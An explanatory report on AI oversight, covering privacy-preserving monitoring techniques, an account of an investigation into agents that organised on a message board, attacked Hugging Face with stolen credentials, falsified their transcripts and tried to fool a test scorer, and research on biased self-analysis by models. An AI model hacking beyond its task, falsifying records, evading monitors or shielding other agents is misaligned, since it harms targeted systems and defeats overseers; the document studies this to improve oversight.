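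The same method catches the false deletion reports. The evaluator lists the 5,000 files that the agent reported as deleted, and the provider lists the 5,000 files still in storage. The 50 files on both lists are the ones that the agent falsely reported as deleted. A search for files that the agent reported keeping but that are gone finds the other 50 false reports. Neither monitor has to open a file on the honest reports.

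However, both monitors must identify files in the same way, so an agent may evade the search by renaming a file. The monitors must also submit honest lists, because a provider that lists every file in the company will get back the authority's entire list.

### Adding up scores that nobody shows

Private set intersection is a special case of secure multiparty computation, in which several parties compute a result from their combined data without showing it to each other. Addition is the easiest operation to follow. Suppose each monitor gives an agent a suspicion score, and a total of 10 or more starts an inquiry. The evaluator's score is 4, the provider's is 7 and the authority's is 2.

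Each monitor splits its score into three random pieces whose sum, ignoring the hundreds digit, equals the score. It keeps one piece and gives one to each of the other two monitors.

| Score | Piece for the evaluator | Piece for the provider | Piece for the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's 4 | 31 | 58 | 15 |
| Provider's 7 | 62 | 20 | 25 |
| Authority's 2 | 44 | 9 | 49 |
| Total, ignoring hundreds | 37 | 87 | 89 |

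Each monitor then announces only the total of the pieces it holds. The three totals add up to 213. Dropping the hundreds leaves 13, the sum of the scores. The inquiry starts, even though no single score reached 10. If the monitors entered 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag, the result would show how many had flagged the agent but not which ones, so a developer could not easily punish a monitor for complaining.

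Two monitors working together could subtract their own scores from the total to learn the third's. Releasing only whether the total reaches 10 would reveal less but take more steps, because the monitors would have to compare numbers that none of them can see. By the late 1980s cryptographers had shown that such methods can in principle compute any function.

The technique is already in use. The Open Data Institute's *PETs in Practice* (2024) describes a web-based system that Boston University built to help a local council on women in the workforce analyse pay gaps in the Boston area.

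### One phone among 150,000

In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014) designed a way for police to compare records under a warrant without exposing bystanders. Their test case was an FBI investigation of bank robberies. The FBI obtained records of about 150,000 users whose phones were near at least one of three banks when it was robbed. One phone had been near all three, and its owner turned out to be one of the robbers. The FBI also received everyone else's numbers, and the public does not know whether it kept or shared them.

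*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) explains the method and presents a faster version. A store holds the phone records under several layers of encryption, one for each participating government agency. The encryption is randomized, so the same phone number looks different each time it appears, and nobody can find matches by reading the store.

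To run a search, each agency in turn replaces its own layer with a temporary one of the kind in the file example, which always disguises a given number the same way. After the last agency does this, copies of the same phone number look identical, so the agencies can count the matches without seeing any numbers. If there are more matches than expected, any agency can delete its temporary key, which stops the search until a court approves a narrower warrant. Otherwise, the agencies decrypt only the matches. A search of 150,000 records took 10.5 minutes, compared with 116.2 minutes for the 2014 version.

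The 2016 paper adds a method for finding a suspect's contacts and their contacts in turn. If each person has 30 contacts, three steps reach 27,000 people, and one call to a popular pizza restaurant links the suspect to all its other customers. The agencies therefore receive the contacts encrypted and decrypt only those that also appear in other evidence.

Segal and colleagues want the law to require public procedures for any use of private information about people not under suspicion, even if the details of an investigation stay secret. AI oversight could follow the same rule, with an evaluator, a cloud provider and a court each holding a key. If three companies reported break-ins, a search could identify an account whose agents had contacted all three at the relevant times. However, a keyholder who can stop an excessive search can also stop a justified one. A developer that captured one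 keyholder could block every search, so it matters that keyholders give reasons when they refuse.

### Five conditions for a controlled flow

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) provides a general framework for such methods. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules, set in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, since it can show that a bag is safe without revealing the bag's contents. The paper divides structured transparency into five components and illustrates them with the example of a letter.

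| Component | In a letter | In the file search |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | The provider processes the authority's list without reading it |
| Output privacy | Leaving out private details | The result doesn't expose files that are on only one list |
| Input verification | The signature | Each monitor can check that the other's list is genuine |
| Output verification | The wax seal | Both can check that the agreed program produced the result |
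| Flow governance | A safe that only the recipient can open | Neither can change the search alone |

The method described above provides input privacy and most of output privacy, but it does not verify the lists. Trask and colleagues point out that privacy and verification are in tension. A driver's licence proves someone's age but also reveals their name and address, and a birth date cut out of the licence would convince nobody. Newer cryptographic tools can sometimes prove a single fact without revealing the rest. But no technique can take back information once someone has received it, so unsealing a record is effectively permanent.

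### Clio and its successors

Anthropic built Clio to learn how people use its Claude models without having staff read their conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Claude reads each conversation and notes its topic, with instructions to omit private details. A program groups similar notes and drops any group with too few accounts or conversations. Claude then summarizes each remaining group and finally removes any summaries that contain private information. In the paper's test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio categorized 94% correctly. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

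Clio can find violations that no single conversation reveals. It uncovered a network of automated accounts using Claude to write spam aimed at search engines, and Anthropic banned the accounts.

Its privacy depends on a model following instructions, so it is hard to say how much could leak. *Urania* (2025), a paper from Google, proposes an alternative based on differential privacy, which mathematically limits what a result can reveal about any one person. The system adds random noise so that including a person's data can make any given result at most *e*^ε times as likely. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and for ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7.

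In Urania, the model that writes the summaries sees only keywords that many conversations share. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, report an attack that tried to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data. The attack scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified imitation of Clio, where 0.5 is chance. The difference is modest, and the test did not include Clio's own privacy layers. The stronger argument for Urania is that its privacy guarantee does not depend on how the model behaves. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies Urania to requests for Google's image generator.

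Google has also tried to prove that its own staff cannot read the data. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system for Google's voice-recording app. A language model sorts users' transcripts by topic inside a protected part of a processor, which is meant to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. Only totals with random noise added leave this hardware. The code is public, and users' phones can check that the hardware is running that code before the hardware can decrypt anything.

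But researchers regularly find ways to spy on sealed hardware. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) therefore adds encryption that lets the server decrypt only a sum of many phones' contributions. Google plans to use this to measure how accurate Android's safety filters are without seeing the messages or images that triggered them. An outside evaluator could measure an AI monitor's error rate in a similar way.

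Anthropic has given outsiders limited use of Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR each wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations, and received only grouped results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical facts from up to 65% of artificial target chats in a local copy of Clio. They dispute that the Imperial audit rules out such an attack. Anthropic considers attacks of this kind possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort.

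These systems are designed to hide individuals. Clio drops small groups, and differential privacy prevents any one account from noticeably changing the result. They can help a monitor find out how often agents ignore an order to stop, but not which agent did so in a particular case. To identify the agent, the monitor still needs a flag, a match or an unsealed record.

### How the protection wears away

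Answers that are harmless individually can reveal private information when combined. If exactly one name in a list of a million is on file, an index that shows whether any name in a group matches will reveal it within 20 searches, because each search can halve the list. Differential privacy makes this loss of privacy measurable. Ten results with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of up to 10, which raises the limit on how much one person's data can change the odds from a factor of 2.7 to about 22,000. Hiding small groups doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations of which 70 show low frustration and 29 medium, so the hidden one must show high frustration. Monitors therefore need a limit on the total number of searches as well as a rule for each search.

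A match also creates pressure to open the file. Once the provider knows that file 12 is on the authority's list, it will want to know whose data it contains, and a refusal may look like a cover-up. Anonymity that depends on a setting is especially easy to give up. Clubic's *Cet outil d'Anthropic permettra à votre patron de surveiller votre travail* describes reports that Anthropic offers to employers about their staff's use of Claude. The reports hide names by default, but an employer can let readers reveal them. The system logs each time someone does so, which at least gives an auditor a record to examine.

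Unsealing can become more intrusive without anyone changing the rule. If every monitor becomes more cautious and its false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 20%, a rule that unseals a case after two flags would open about 1,030 innocent cases instead of 277. Officials may also lower the threshold after a disaster, as OpenAI loosened its criteria for police referrals after the Tumbler Ridge attack. Publishing how many innocent cases the monitors open each year would make both changes visible.

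Anthropic found that poorly worded questions produced misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because no one could read the conversations. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where nothing went wrong. Anthropic removed all the answers to one question from Oxford's results because it suspected the prompt was badly phrased. Testing questions on public conversations helped only partly, since those conversations differ from how people use Claude. A statistical check is therefore not enough when a match leads to an accusation against a developer or user. Before anyone acts on the match, an independent person should open the matching records and let the accused respond to them.

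All the monitors depend on the shared program, so a fault in it can mislead them all at once. Trask and colleagues call the general difficulty the recursive oversight problem, because whoever oversees the information needs overseeing too. If the code is public, as Lagzdin and Ramage describe, outsiders can check which program ran, provided that someone competent reads it. If the program includes a language model, reading the code will not show whether the model judges the evidence correctly, so the monitors would also have to test it on cases with known answers. A later section considers what happens when that model is the system under investigation.

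## What happened when the model under investigation read the evidence?

In August 2026, three outside researchers investigated the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part. They had far too much evidence to read themselves, so they gave most of it to other agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies by these agents, but caught careless errors and some summaries that were too favorable to the attackers.

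The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), was published on 26 August. It also gives an unusually frank account of what could be wrong with their method.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. It also covered events only up to 13 July, although agents went on compromising OpenAI's own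 systems after that.

The investigators had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they used about $400,000 worth. The company also turned off the filters that had at first stopped the model from analysing material about hacking.

The investigators could read what the main model in the attack had written, but they could not question it or run it again under different conditions to test their explanations. About 95% of the agents ran this internal research model, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, so that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data.

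OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had more than 100. The investigators say they marked every removal that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

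### Who chose the transcripts?

OpenAI chose the transcripts. It first supplied about 80, which left out most of the relevant activity, and then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. It also supplied the contents of the main message board the agents had used to communicate. The board had 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files, and the investigators reduced the entries to just over 70,000 messages and files.

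The investigators used the messages to test whether the set of transcripts was complete. Some agent must have written each message, so a complete set should show who wrote it. They picked 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned Hugging Face, and an analysis agent could find who wrote only three of the 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

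On 3 August the investigators had asked for broader data, but offered to publish with a warning if OpenAI preferred to move faster. OpenAI accepted. After the investigators reported the gap in their next draft, OpenAI changed its mind and provided 1,196 more transcripts. It chose these by a much simpler rule, handing over the transcripts of the same test from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. This rule did not depend on OpenAI's view of which transcripts mattered. The investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts, including the earlier ones.

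The investigators repeated the test on 100 new messages. An analysis agent traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced each one and identified the likely author of six more. The investigators concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. They had records of only slightly more than 90% of it, because many transcripts had gaps or ended early.

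The sample is too small to justify quite so much confidence, since one failure in 100 is compatible with a true gap of about 5%. The tracing also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, although a person can check a claimed match by looking for the message in the transcript. More importantly, the test cannot reveal agents that never used this board. The investigators found that some agents had also communicated elsewhere, though those exchanges probably made up only a small part of the relevant messages.

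### How the analysis agents worked

Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Even a transcript of two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, would take a person about 100 hours to read, and 1,300 of that length would take about 65 years of full-time work.

The investigators used a procedure with three main steps:

1. GPT-5.6 Sol went through all the transcripts in long sections, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
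2. An analysis agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others. It returned to the transcripts for context, sometimes sending further agents to read a whole one, and wrote up its conclusions.
3. The investigators read these write-ups and compared selected passages with the transcripts and messages.

The investigators ran 12 such searches on the full set. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators did not have time to read much of the output from several searches, including one on how the agents organised themselves into teams. Spot checks were also slow, because a message or a line of reasoning rarely made sense without a lot of surrounding text. The investigators write that they had to "defer to these agents to a substantial extent".

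### What the investigation found

The attack began during a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. The test's creators intended this to be possible for every program, but they estimate that it is impossible for 30% to 40% of them. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found the message board, which one agent had set up in a shared store of software.

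Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret string for any task. They could have submitted it and passed, but they had read the paper describing the test and believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool one. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort and was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

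Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, but this rarely stopped them. The following findings all rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts.

| Finding | Known weakness |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | The count includes preparation, such as looking for exposed credentials |
| Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest time, 97 were interested in the scorer | The investigators did not check the labels in detail |
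| Three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did | Some of the ten cases the model reported were false |
| At least 96 transcripts contain entries that the agents falsified | The search missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the board |
| Agents rarely reasoned about deceiving humans | The search could have missed a few much stronger cases |

The 96 transcripts with falsified entries make up over 7% of the total, so the agents had corrupted part of the evidence before anyone analysed it. Every falsification the investigators saw was a small, obvious test, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. The investigators looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but they could not rule it out.

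### Errors that went unnoticed

Wijk and colleagues describe three limitations. The first is that the analysis agents probably made errors that nobody caught. Some of the known errors took a while to find. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, told to look for anything interesting, made many claims that did not hold up when checked, although it also found some real conflicts between agents.

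The most serious miss was the falsified entries, which the first search for deception did not find. The investigators discovered them only on their last visit, when they followed up the results of an earlier search. If OpenAI had not invited them back a second time, they might have published without one of their main findings.

These errors are consistent with METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. The August investigators think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written more useful reports. Changing the instructions improved the agents' work somewhat.

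The agents did better on a task whose results the investigators could check. The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so analysis agents helped build a method to estimate the times from clock readings in the text. The investigators tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and comparing each with its estimate. In about 139,000 trials, the typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. No similar test exists for whether an agent meant to deceive somebody, because nobody has a list of correct answers.

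### Taking the attacker's point of view

The second limitation is bias. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, without questioning it.

In the clearest example, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and labelled the change as temporary diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that these actions were malicious and deceptive, and the investigators call its account substantially misleading.

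They then had another analysis agent review the episode. It suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound *more* concerning than it was, because the attacking agent had approval from the other agents on the message board and, as far as it knew, might have had the repository owner's approval too.

Approval from fellow attackers does not excuse using stolen credentials. But some of the attacking agents had made a similar mistake, taking their concerns to the message board as if it had the authority to settle them. The second analysis agent, which ran the same model as the first, was even more lenient.

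The investigators suspect that the analysis agents were too charitable about deception, but also that they may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were. Assuming that everything was worse than the summaries suggest would therefore not correct the bias. The finding most likely to be distorted is that the agents under investigation rarely tried to deceive humans, because an analysis agent that excuses deception will report less of it. OpenAI's own researchers also had the impression that such deception was rare, and their separate search for severe deception had found nothing notable, although it was still under way.

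### Could the analysis agents have lied?

The third limitation is that the investigators had no reliable protection against deliberate deception by the analysis agents. During the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity that it knew was unwanted. The investigators feared that reading about this cooperation might make the analysis agents more likely to collude too. METR's May report had also found that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

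The investigators noticed no specific lie. In the repository case, they saw no evidence that either analysis agent had deliberately played down the deception. However, they are not confident that they would have detected a lie, so their finding offers limited reassurance. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the analysis agents would lie about something important. Finding nothing would lower that chance to about 5% if the investigators would have noticed such a lie half the time, but only to about 9% if they would have noticed it one time in ten.

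### Why the investigators stand by their findings

The main findings do not depend on one summary or one record. The investigators read many messages themselves, along with passages of the transcripts, including some chosen at random and some suggested by OpenAI's researchers. They could usually match a message on the board with the transcript of the agent that wrote it. According to both Hugging Face and the transcripts, Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

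The investigators argue that the small tests of falsification they saw were a long way from tampering that leaves no trace. If any agents had got that far, the investigators would expect to find some intermediate attempts, and they found none. The argument is reasonable for the period they studied, but they accept that it is weaker after 13 July, when the agents gained more control over OpenAI's systems.

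They are less sure of their account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand. But they say a similar investigation in the time available would have been completely infeasible without AI.

OpenAI's own report, published the same day, drew partly on this investigation, so it provides less independent confirmation than it may seem to. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, whereas OpenAI had commented on several drafts of theirs. Where the two reports agree, a claim in one may come from the other. OpenAI says it also worked with other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of the incident.

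### Would this work with more determined models?

The investigation benefited from the agents' openness, as they discussed their cheating in their reasoning and made little effort to hide it from people. In June, before the attack, METR (2026) had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and found it reassuring that the model's bad tendencies were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous ones. METR warned that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such signs, since they might have learned to evade detection. Similarly, if a later model served as an analysis agent and its summaries no longer favoured the attackers, investigators would not know whether it had become fairer or had learned to hide its bias.

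In a post on X, Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI. His main conclusion was that researchers do not yet have good ways to understand or oversee what large groups of agents are doing and trying to achieve. He noted that the analysis agents were about as capable as the attacking agents they studied. The investigators therefore lacked the advantage of using a clearly more capable model to read the transcripts.

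Hugging Face used a model from a developer other than OpenAI for its own investigation. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that its security team first tried Anthropic's Claude models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack commands. The team then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own hardware. GLM 5.2 had played no part in the attack, and OpenAI did not control it. It could still have made mistakes or shared some of GPT-5.6 Sol's blind spots. Wijk and colleagues do not say whether OpenAI would have let them run another company's model on its transcripts.

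## When can an overseer trust the monitored system's own analysis?

In most cases, the August investigators' analysis agents were reading about another OpenAI model, and in a small share they were reading about copies of themselves. An overseer can generally choose among four kinds of analyst.

| Analyst | What it shares with the system under review | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| The same running system | Everything, including the conversation in which it acted | Nothing |
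| Another copy of the model | Training, and so its habits, blind spots and any hidden aims | It starts without the earlier conversation |
| A different model from the same developer | Often much of the training data and methods, and the developer's control | The weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts |
| A model from another developer | Public training data and some common errors | Most of the training, and the company behind it, which may be a competitor |

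Self-analysis includes analysis by the running system and by its copies. The running system may have information about why it acted that no other analyst has, so its account can be useful evidence, but it is poorly placed to judge its own actions.

### Models judging their own work

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether ten models judge an action more leniently when they have just taken it. In one task, a model wrote a patch (a correction to a program) and then rated it in the same conversation. For comparison, another copy of the model rated the same patch in a new conversation, where it was presented as material from the user.

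When the model rated patches in a new conversation, it rated a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated its patch later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. Ratings were higher in these two cases, mainly for faulty patches. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve a patch of their own that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

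Giving a model more time to reason did not reliably help. Telling it in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference, although *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias judges in both directions. The obvious precaution, moving the evidence to a new conversation without saying who produced it, may not be enough. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and a new conversation did not stop the August analysis agents from adopting the attackers' point of view.

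A copy may also favour text that its own model wrote, which researchers call self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because the model's own answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model comparing its answers with those of a much weaker model may be right to choose its own every time. To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores that models give their own answers with trusted reference scores. In *UDA* (2025), self-preference on one set of questions ranged across models from −38% to +90%, so some models underrated their own answers.

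Giving the judge a list of criteria does not remove self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether judges favor their own answers merely because the text seems familiar to them. Even among the quarter of answers that each judge found most familiar, the paper's measure of self-preference was 1.48 on programming problems and 1.03 on health questions, where 1 means no bias. Self-preference also increased with the length of the answer. That is worrying for an investigation with transcripts of several million tokens, though nobody seems to have measured the effect at that length.

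A model can also be biased toward other models in its family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied models that handle both images and text, including several built on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. When one of these Qwen-based models judged another, it favored the other model's output in nine of the 12 pairings. An overseer who wants an unrelated analyst should therefore check which model the analyst was built on as well as which company sells it.

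### What is a clearance worth?

Suppose an analyst reviews 1,000 cases, 100 of which are violations. It clears 95% of the innocent cases and misses 20% of the violations by honest mistake. The value of its clearances depends on whether it reports the 80 violations it finds.

| What the analyst does | Violations cleared | Innocent cases cleared | Chance that a cleared case is a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
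| Reports all it finds | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Conceals half | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| Conceals all | 100 | 855 | 10.5% |

If the analyst is honest, its clearance lowers the chance of a violation from 10% to 2.3%. If it conceals every violation it finds, its clearance is worthless. The chance of a violation among cleared cases rises slightly above 10%, because the analyst still accuses 45 cases, all of them innocent, which removes them from the cleared group.

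The analyst doesn't have to lie for this to happen. If it finds excuses for half the violations it notices, it leaves the same 60 violations among the cleared cases as if it had deliberately concealed half. An overseer therefore can't rule out the 6.6% just by establishing that the analyst isn't deceitful.

The overseer doesn't know which row of the table applies. If there is a 90% chance that the analyst reports every violation it finds and a 10% chance that it conceals them all, a cleared case has a 3.2% chance of being a violation. That figure is an average of two outcomes. The analyst has probably let 20 violations through, but there is a 10% chance that it has let all 100 through. Having the same model review more cases does not reduce that risk.

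### Why is an accusation easier to trust?

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sellers who can prove what they say. Suppose a mechanic has graded a used car from 1 to 5, and everyone knows that the seller has a certificate showing the grade. A seller with a 5 will show it. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has at most a 4, so a seller with a 4 does better by showing the certificate too. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, and only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing it. Buyers can therefore work out every car's grade, even though nobody forces sellers to disclose it.

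In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled claims that nobody can check. Suppose an analyst knows how serious a case is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The overseer wants a response that matches the seriousness, and the analyst wants one that is milder by 0.1. The overseer can't trust an exact report, because the analyst would understate the seriousness. Here the most informative stable arrangement has only two messages, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7", and the overseer responds with 0.35 to the first and 0.85 to the second. At exactly 0.7, the analyst would like a response of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. If the analyst wants a response milder by 0.25 or more, its messages convey nothing.

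An accusation that cites a passage is similar to the certificate, because the overseer can check it without trusting the analyst. The overseer can open the transcript, read the passage with enough context, and decide whether it shows a violation. A clearance is a claim about everything the analyst read, so checking it fully would mean reading all of that material again. It is therefore more like the uncheckable messages, and its value depends on how closely the analyst's aims match the overseer's.

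### Where the comparison with sellers breaks down

Silence counts against a car seller because the owner of a good car could have shown a certificate of its condition. An innocent AI system has no equivalent, since no single passage proves that it never did anything wrong. If offering incriminating passages is voluntary, a guilty system and an innocent one can both truthfully say that they have none to *offer*, so the overseer can't treat silence as a confession. An analyst may also be silent because it missed the evidence. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when buyers are unsure whether sellers have any information to disclose, some sellers can safely stay silent.

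The comparison also assumes that the certificate is genuine. Agents can falsify their own transcripts, as Wijk and colleagues found, so a cited passage may be inaccurate even if the analyst quotes it faithfully. The overseer should check the passage against a record the system could not alter.

A seller always gains from a higher price, but it is much less clear whether a copy of a model has any stake in clearing another copy. The copy making the accusation may be trained to admit faults, or it may produce weak accusations because someone asked it to find anything suspicious. An overseer therefore can't treat its accusation like a confession, which people believe partly because it harms the person who makes it.

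A buyer meets a seller once, but an overseer can run the same model thousands of times on cases with known answers, and can reword the question to see whether the verdict changes. Such tests are better evidence of reliability than the model's own assessment. According to Mahran, when a system may be uncooperative, its own report of which distinctions it can draw adds nothing to testing.

### One analyst that reads everything

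Dividing the evidence among monitors can put them at a disadvantage to the system they oversee. The system may have information about how all its actions are related, while each monitor sees only some of the records. Suppose the system tells the outside evaluator that it deleted a customer's file, and tells the cloud provider that it kept the file as a backup. Each explanation may sound reasonable on its own, and the monitors can find the contradiction only by comparing them. The monitors should therefore share the system's answers to their questions, even if they keep their own records separate.

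Mahran proves a related result about a system that controls one source of evidence, such as its written reasoning. If the evaluator checks the sources against one another, the system can hide only what none of the sources outside its influence reveals. Dividing oversight among separate monitors can prevent this check.

The monitors could all send their records to a sealed analyst, an AI model inside protected hardware that reads everything but releases only flags. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) sets out three conditions for using a model as a trusted third party. The model must keep nothing after the job, information may leave only by routes fixed in advance, and the parties must have reason to trust the model.

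Duddu and He (2026) built a prototype, described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. In one of their examples, two parties have secret lists of suspicious bank accounts and want to know which types of fraud appear on both. Ordinary private set intersection looks for identical or nearly identical entries, but a language model can match entries by meaning. For the three monitors, such a model might connect "the customer list" in a transcript with a file that an agent had renamed.

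Their system works in four steps:

1. Each party sends its data in encrypted form, and only the protected hardware can decrypt it.
2. A model that the researchers trained to resist requests for private details produces an answer.
3. A second model from a different company checks the answer for leaks, and rewrites it if necessary.
4. The hardware signs a record of which models ran, on which data and with what result.

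The researchers also make the model run for a fixed length of time, so that the running time doesn't reveal the length of the answer. They report negligible leakage of private details, but they tested small models on public material such as encyclopedia articles, had to specify in advance which details were private, and did not address attacks on the hardware. The signed record proves which model produced a verdict, but an overseer can't tell from it whether the verdict is right.

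A flag alone reveals very little private information, but it gives the monitors no passage to check the accusation against. A reasonable compromise is for the sealed analyst to name the relevant records with each flag, and for the monitors to open only those. In the example of 1,000 cases, an honest analyst flags 80 violations and 45 innocent cases, so people read 125 files and leave 875 closed.

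The greater danger is that one fallible analyst replaces several fallible monitors. For violations that each monitor could recognise from its own records, three independent monitors under the any-flag rule miss 6.4%, whereas the sealed analyst misses 20% if it is honest and all of them if it conceals what it finds. If the monitors keep working and the analyst is added as a fourth source of flags, the four together miss 1.3% when the analyst is honest and its errors are independent, and 6.4% when it conceals everything. As long as the analyst's clearance never cancels a monitor's flag, adding it can increase false alarms but can't reduce detection.

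That safeguard doesn't help with violations that only the combined records reveal. The monitors catch none of these alone, so they depend entirely on the sealed analyst in the cases where they are least able to check whether it has failed to report a violation. This is a strong reason not to use a copy of the monitored system as the analyst. A copy would also read every monitor's evidence, which is safe only if it keeps nothing afterwards.

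### Checking the analyst

An overseer who reads the cited passages catches false and exaggerated accusations but doesn't see what the analyst left out. A genuine passage can also mislead when read without its context.

To find omissions, people have to read some of the cleared cases, and they should choose them at random because the analyst might otherwise steer them towards harmless ones. Suppose investigators read 50 cleared cases from the earlier example and recognise every violation they see. They can expect to find about one violation if the analyst is honest and five if it conceals everything. The chance of finding none is about 30% in the first case and under 1% in the second, so 50 cases are enough to expose an analyst that conceals everything.

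Random sampling works much less well when violations are rare. If one case in 1,000 is a violation and the analyst clears every case, investigators would have to read about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. They would also miss any violation that can't be recognised from a single record.

An overseer needs fewer readers to check the analyst if it uses cases with known answers. It can mix confirmed violations with the real cases and count how many the analyst reports. Even if the analyst reports all 20 confirmed violations, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. As in the August investigation, it is also easier to establish firmly when an agent acted than why.

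In the patch experiment, the leniency often disappeared when a model rated another model's work, even if the conversation presented that work as the rater's own. Khullar and colleagues warn that developers who test a monitor only on such examples will overestimate it. An overseer who plans to use self-analysis should therefore test it on violations that the same model really committed. Good results are still weaker evidence if the model can recognise a test, because it may behave differently on real cases.

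A separate analysis by an unrelated model protects against concealment as well as carelessness. Suppose two analysts with the error rates used above both clear a case.

| Two clearances from | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| Honest analysts with independent errors | 0.5% |
| Honest analysts whose misses have a correlation of 0.42 | 1.3% |
| One honest analyst and one that conceals everything | 2.4% |

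The correlation of 0.42 was reported earlier for leading models from different companies, though on a different task. Even in the worst of these combinations, the overseer is about as well off as with one honest analyst. Two copies of the monitored model don't offer this protection, because if one conceals violations, the other probably does too.

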